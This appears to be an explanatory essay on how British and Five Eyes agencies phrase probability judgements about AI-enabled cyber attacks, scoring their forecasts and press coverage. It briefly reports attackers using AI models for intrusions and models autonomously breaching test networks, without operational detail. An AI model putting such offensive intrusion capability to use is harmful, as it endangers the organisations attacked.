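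## How agencies word their judgements and forecasts

British intelligence assessors use a fixed scale that matches phrases to probability ranges. When the NCSC writes in a formal assessment that an attack is "highly likely", it means a chance of 80 to 90%. Its press releases, speeches and blog posts use looser wording, and the Five Eyes statement of June 2026 doesn't use the scale. The public can therefore see the same forecast expressed with different degrees of certainty.

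### The probability yardstick

The scale is called the PHIA probability yardstick, after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for the British government's intelligence analysts. The NCSC says its assessors use the yardstick "every time we make an assessment, judgement, or prediction".

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
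| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges separate neighbouring phrases, so an analyst who puts an event at 78% has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely". Some phrases are easy to misread without the table. "Realistic possibility" means almost an even chance, though it may sound like "not impossible". Events that the assessors call "unlikely" should still happen about three times in ten.

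One outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If the NCSC calls 20 separate events highly likely, 16 to 18 of them should happen, so two to four misses would be consistent with its forecasts.

Assessors also use the yardstick for judgements about the present. In May 2025 the NCSC wrote that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI". The phrase expresses how sure the assessors were that this was happening.

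The yardstick expresses how likely an outcome is, not how large it will be, so a judgement that AI will almost certainly increase the number of attacks comes true whether the number rises by 2% or 200%.

### January 2024

The first of three assessments, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, looked about two years ahead. It refers only to "AI" and never uses the word "frontier". It said that all types of attacker, state or criminal, skilled or not, were "already using AI, to varying degrees". That sentence has no yardstick phrase, so the NCSC was stating it as a fact. Its main forecast was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks.

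The NCSC also forecast how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage. It called this help "uplift", which is an effect in the sense used earlier because it is a gain over what the attacker could have done without AI.

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised crime | Less skilled attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
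| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving between machines | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

In the NCSC's key, "uplift" on its own ranks above "moderate uplift", though a hurried reader would probably assume the reverse. Unlike the other entries, "realistic possibility of uplift" indicates how likely a gain was for the most capable states, not how large it would be.

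The forecast assumed that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur in the period. The glossary gave artificial general intelligence as an example, so the assumption technically held. But models still improved enormously, enough to make the forecast's row on moving between machines outdated. By September 2025 the espionage group GTG-1002 was using Claude for much of that work, with people approving the main steps. The row's rating of "minimal" now looks low, although the group may have saved labour without gaining a new ability.

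The assessors also expected the need for high-quality training data to limit who could use AI in sophisticated attacks. They judged it a realistic possibility that this limit would matter less as better models spread. It did come to matter less. The lone hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen access to somebody else's model and needed no training data.

The NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would "indicate" that attackers had harnessed AI. But attacks can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. If assessors treat any rise as evidence of AI, only a fall could disprove their main forecast that AI will increase attacks.

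### May 2025

The second assessment, which covered the period to 2027, did use "frontier AI". Its glossary has a version of the British government's 2023 definition. One of its key judgements, about what defenders will need, is that keeping pace with "frontier AI" capabilities "will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience". The judgements about attackers all refer instead to "AI", "AI-enabled tools" or commercial and open-source models.

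The assessors' central forecast was that AI would almost certainly continue to make *elements* of intrusions more effective and efficient, increasing the frequency and intensity of attacks. They judged it highly likely that AI would do this by improving existing techniques. They saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same.

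They saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027. They therefore concluded that a divide would almost certainly open between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not.

The assessment also contains the sentence "Technical surprise is likely." On the yardstick, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance, in this case of something the assessors did not expect. The warning was honest and turned out to be right, but it doesn't excuse an error in any particular forecast, because a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance could have allowed for surprises in that figure.

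### November 2026

The third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, came out alongside the NCSC's annual review and covers the period to 2028. Most of the judgements that reached the public came through press reports of the review, and the wording of those reports differs in places.

According to Eastern Eye, the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure "between now and 2028". It also thinks Russia and China are highly likely to use AI more routinely in cyber operations by then. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, gives the second forecast as nation states "will be able to use AI" in their operations by 2028. The NCSC can't have meant that, because a year earlier it had already described groups linked to four states as using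 language models.

In its own summary of the review's AI chapter, the NCSC calls AI "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Its comparable judgements in 2024 and 2025 used "almost certainly", a stronger term, though only a reader who knows the yardstick would notice the difference. The change is more likely to come from a different drafter summarising a slightly different claim than from the NCSC becoming less sure that AI would help attackers, since the evidence for that grew most during the same period.

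None of these reported judgements is about frontier AI. techUK's summary uses the term only in describing DROMOS, a defensive project that uses frontier AI to look for flaws in government code and found hundreds of possible ones in a pilot. But in December the NCSC's blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* tied "frontier AI models" to the risk facing every organisation. The post was about AISI's test results, so its evidence was again of what models can do, not of what attackers had done with them.

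### "Unlikely to 2027"

The May 2025 forecast most tested by events is that the "development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027." The next sentence was firmer and had no yardstick phrase: skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

The record of hostile use mostly supports the NCSC's judgement. People chose the targets in the Chinese and Russian espionage campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, and on 21 November 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described attacks as not yet fully autonomous. A possible exception is JadePuffer, the ransomware operation of July 2026 that one academic paper attributes entirely to a language model. Whether it is an exception depends on how advanced it was, and the NCSC never defined "advanced".

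In tests, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and two models took over AISI's Zero Energy network in December, both without a skilled attacker in the loop. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the December result didn't prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Whether the forecast held depends on what the NCSC meant by "development". If it meant that no attacker would carry out such an attack, the forecast still held in December 2026. If it meant that the ability would not exist, the forecast had probably failed within 14 months. The first reading fits better, since the passage is about what attackers will do. But "unlikely to 2027" was a poor guide for any company director who used it to judge how fast the technology would move.

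An "unlikely" event can happen without discrediting the forecast, because the word allows for it. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25 each time. If the event happened, the NCSC's forecast scored worse than a 50% forecast would have, but much better than a forecast of a "remote chance".

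Other official forecasts can be set beside this one.

| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NCSC, 2024: advanced uses of AI "unlikely to be realised before 2025" | Held, on the public record |
| NCSC, 2025: better versions of existing techniques, not new kinds of threat | Held for known attacks, less so for tests |
| NCSC, 2025: a wider range of attackers would gain AI-enabled intrusion tools | Happened, as the students and the hacktivist show |
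| AISI, November 2025: the length of cyber tasks that models can do doubles every eight months | Too slow, revised within three months |
| AISI: no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy | Wrong, two did |

Forecasts about attackers' behaviour have held up rather well, but models have improved faster than forecast. AISI had warned that its evidence could not show when models would reach a particular threshold, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Five forecasts from two related bodies are a small sample, and AISI's two were about its own tests. If there is a pattern, it is that these bodies expect both attackers and models to change slowly, and have been right only about attackers.

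Those two habits cannot coexist indefinitely. Attackers get better tools when models improve, even if they take a year or two to change how they work.

### What "highly likely" by 2028 commits the NCSC to

The ransomware forecast is the easiest of the 2026 judgements to check, because it describes an event. It comes true if, by the deadline, attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on part of the UK's critical national infrastructure. The attack doesn't have to involve a frontier model, and the AI doesn't have to affect the outcome.

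Even the deadline in the NCSC's forecast is uncertain. The Straits Times gives it as "by 2028", whereas The News' *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* gives it as "before 2028". The forecast covers about 26 months if "by 2028" means by the end of that year, but 14 if it means before the year begins.

Suppose the chance is 85% over 26 months and the risk is the same every month. The monthly risk is then about 7%, and the chance of an attack within the first 14 months is:

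1 − 0.15^(14/26) ≈ 0.64, or 64%

That is only "likely" on the yardstick. Conversely, an 85% chance within 14 months implies about 97% within 26, which is "almost certain". A disagreement about one word can therefore move the same forecast up or down a category. The assessment's stated scope, "to 2028", could mean the start or the end of that year, though the end seems the more natural reading for a forecast made in late 2026 that officials also described as covering two years.

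"AI-powered malware" is even more ambiguous. It could mean malware that consults a model while it runs, which Google's analysts have already seen attackers deploy, or malware that someone wrote with a model's help. The NCSC had judged in 2025 that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to write basic malware. On the second reading, then, the forecast would be easy to fulfil, for example by a ransomware gang attacking a hospital with a program that a chatbot had helped to write.

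The following invented cases all take place before the end of 2028.

| What happens | Does the forecast come true? |
|---|---|
| A gang locks a hospital group's systems with malware that consults a model as it spreads | Yes |
| The same attack, but a model only helped to write the malware | On the looser reading |
| An AI agent breaks into a water company, and the gang locks it with ordinary ransomware | Doubtful, since the AI isn't in the malware |
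| A state wipes a power company's computers with AI-powered malware and asks for no ransom | No |
| AI-powered ransomware locks Pellow Freight | Probably not, although transport is a critical sector |
| Protection software stops AI-powered ransomware at an airport before it locks anything | Unclear, because "attack" may or may not include attempts |
| No such case ever becomes public | Apparently no |

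Pellow Freight, an invented company, is in a critical sector, but the country could manage without its 200 lorries. A large haulier that supplied most of a region's hospitals would be harder to classify.

The last row is the most likely to be disputed. Investigators may not detect the AI's role in an attack that meets every condition, and the NCSC may know of a case that it can't publish. The absence of a public case would therefore be weaker evidence against the forecast than a public case would be for it. But an agency that explained every apparent failure by pointing to secret or undetected cases would not be making a forecast, because nothing could show that it was wrong.

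A forecast of 85% gets a Brier score of about 0.02 if the event happens and about 0.72 if it doesn't, which is a heavy penalty for one forecast. The NCSC's forecast here is easier to prove wrong than its statement that AI would increase attacks, which gave no amount. It would be easier still to prove wrong if the NCSC had published a definition of AI-powered malware.

In the same week, Horne also spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. This forecast is much harder to score because "real prospect" isn't on the yardstick. It sounds like "realistic possibility", but a listener could easily take it to mean near-certainty.

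An earlier NCSC forecast may already be coming true. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think-tank RUSI, reports the agency's judgement that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC described automated attacks on familiar weaknesses in several sectors. Without a number, readers cannot tell whether these attacks are "at scale".

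### The Five Eyes statement, sentence by sentence

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote their joint statement for company boards, and it reads differently from an assessment, with no yardstick, glossary or figures. Here are its main sentences about the threat, sorted by the four kinds of claim: tested capability, access, observed use and effect.

| Wording | Subject | Time | Kind of claim |
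|---|---|---|---|
| AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats" | AI | Present | Effect |
| Models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" | Frontier AI | Future | Capability, but as a forecast |
| They will be "fundamentally transforming" attack and defence | Frontier AI | Future | Capability or effect |
| AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" | AI | Present | Access and effect |
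| It is "shrinking the window" between finding a flaw and exploiting it | AI | Present | Effect |
| "Adversaries are already using AI to move faster and more effectively" | AI | Present | Use and effect |
| Assumptions about risk "can become outdated in months, not years" | Frontier AI | Present and future | None of the four |

The agencies discuss frontier AI only in sentences about the future. When they describe what attackers do now, they refer to AI in general. They report no tested capability, although they could have cited the results AISI had published for Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the preceding weeks. Four of the seven sentences are claims about an effect, which need the most evidence, but the statement gives none for them.

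The agencies may well have had evidence that they couldn't publish. But an assessor could say, without exposing a source, whether "faster" means faster than the same group was a year earlier or faster than groups without AI.

The central forecast, that models will exceed expectations, is also oddly worded. Anyone who anticipates this has already raised their own expectations, so the forecast means that the agencies expected more than industry did. Readers can't check that without knowing what industry expected in June 2026, which the statement doesn't give. The nearest public test is AISI's failed prediction about Zero Energy. AISI is a government institute, not part of industry, but its staff were probably better informed than most companies, so the agencies seem to have been right about the direction.

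"Fundamentally transforming" is too vague to score, and "months" could mean anything up to two years. Help Net Security reports that Haigh's December post called one judgement about the newest models possible and "perhaps likely", which spans two or three lines of the yardstick.

Six organisations had to agree on the June text, and they don't share a scale for expressing probability. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses "very likely", which isn't on the British probability yardstick. It is also reasonable, up to a point, to leave probabilities out of a short statement for directors, but the agencies could easily have added one sentence on how sure they were.

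### From "highly likely" to "will"

Computer Weekly wrote in its headline that AI-powered attacks were "just months away", but its article quotes the agencies as saying that adversaries were already using AI. The headline therefore understated the agencies' claim about current use and made their forecast more definite.

CNN's headline described AI breaching government and business defences within months. The statement never mentions governments as targets. The most serious consequence it describes is that badly handled breaches could become "major operational and financial crises", which is far less serious than AI bringing down a government. Even a successful break-in at a ministry would not do that. Chinese hackers were in the Canadian government's networks for four years without bringing it down.

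Like journalists, the NCSC and a minister have dropped hedges when publicising its assessments. In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC judged that better access for criminals would "likely contribute" to the global ransomware threat. In the accompanying press release, it wrote that AI "is expected to increase" the threat. In the May 2025 assessment, it judged that a digital divide would almost certainly exist, and in the press release it wrote that one "will emerge". Pat McFadden, the minister who launched that assessment, said AI "is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. Changing "likely" to "is expected to" loses more information than changing "almost certainly" to "will", because "is expected to" could mean a 55% or a 90% chance, while "almost certainly" already meant at least 95%.

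In November 2026, the NCSC published a news release, *Cyber chief*, with a headline that described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline gives no probability, and it replaces a narrow event (AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack) with a much broader one. ABC News used "will" in the headline of *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) and "likely" in the summary beneath it. ITPro wrote that infrastructure was likely to suffer "repeated" attacks, probably from hostile states.

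ITPro's version seems to merge the forecast about ransomware, which is mostly a criminal business, with the forecast about states. Merging forecasts changes the odds, because if two independent events each have an 85% chance, the chance of both is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Two "highly likely" judgements therefore combine into one that is only "likely".

Horne's prepared speech described China as highly likely to have the intent, and as best positioned, to use AI against critical infrastructure. The Straits Times ran a summary, labelled as AI-generated, above its Reuters story that called China "the most likely and capable actor" behind an attack. These are different claims, because the country best placed to carry out an attack may still be less likely to do so than a ransomware gang seeking money.

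Some errors understate the forecasts rather than exaggerate them. techUK changed "highly likely" to "likely", and in 2025 Tech Monitor wrote that AI would "likely" improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws, where the assessment had "almost certainly". The words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary English, but on the yardstick Tech Monitor's change lowered the forecast by at least 20 percentage points.

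### Old weaknesses and familiar advice

A director might fairly complain that she learned very little from the June statement. It names no model, describes no attack and gives no measure of how much faster adversaries have become. Its five practical actions, which a consultant could have recommended to Pellow Freight in 2015, are to expose fewer systems, install patches faster, deal with unsupported technology, tighten access and rehearse for incidents.

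The agencies conceded part of this in the text, writing that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent". The NCSC has since argued in its annual review, as quoted by techUK, that "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them", which would explain why the advice is not new.

The attacks that the NCSC described in November were faster and cheaper but exploited nothing new. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's judgement that the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability". Artex, the framework that received the most attention, was reportedly also behind an incident at the European Commission.

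An old weakness can become dangerous simply because it becomes cheaper to find. Suppose a specialist charges a ransomware gang £1,200 to search a company like Pellow for a forgotten flaw, and one search in 50 leads to a £20,000 ransom. Each search brings in £400 on average, so the gang would lose £800 per search and leaves companies of that size alone. If an agent can do the search for £20, the gang makes an average of £380 each time. Pellow can then no longer safely ignore the flaw, even though the flaw hasn't changed, and the right response is the one the consultant would have given in 2015.

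This is a better answer to the complaint about familiar advice than to the one about missing detail. If the weaknesses, tools and techniques are all old, then "sophistication" and "fundamentally transforming" were strong words to use in June. The agencies could reply that June's warning was about frontier models and November's observation was about attackers using cheap open models. That would be a good reply, but readers would have to distinguish between two kinds of AI that the statement itself did not separate.

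The argument also doesn't cover everything the agencies warned about. In the June statement, they expect new zero-day vulnerabilities, and in AISI's December test the models devised techniques of their own. Faster patching doesn't help Pellow against a zero-day. Separating its systems and watching them closely would help, and both are also old advice, but they cost much more than installing an update.

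The warning would be more useful if it specified how quickly a company needs to patch. The June statement calls for patching to "accelerate" but gives no figure. Haigh's December advice set a standard of "within hours, not days", and Pellow's IT manager can immediately tell that she doesn't meet it.
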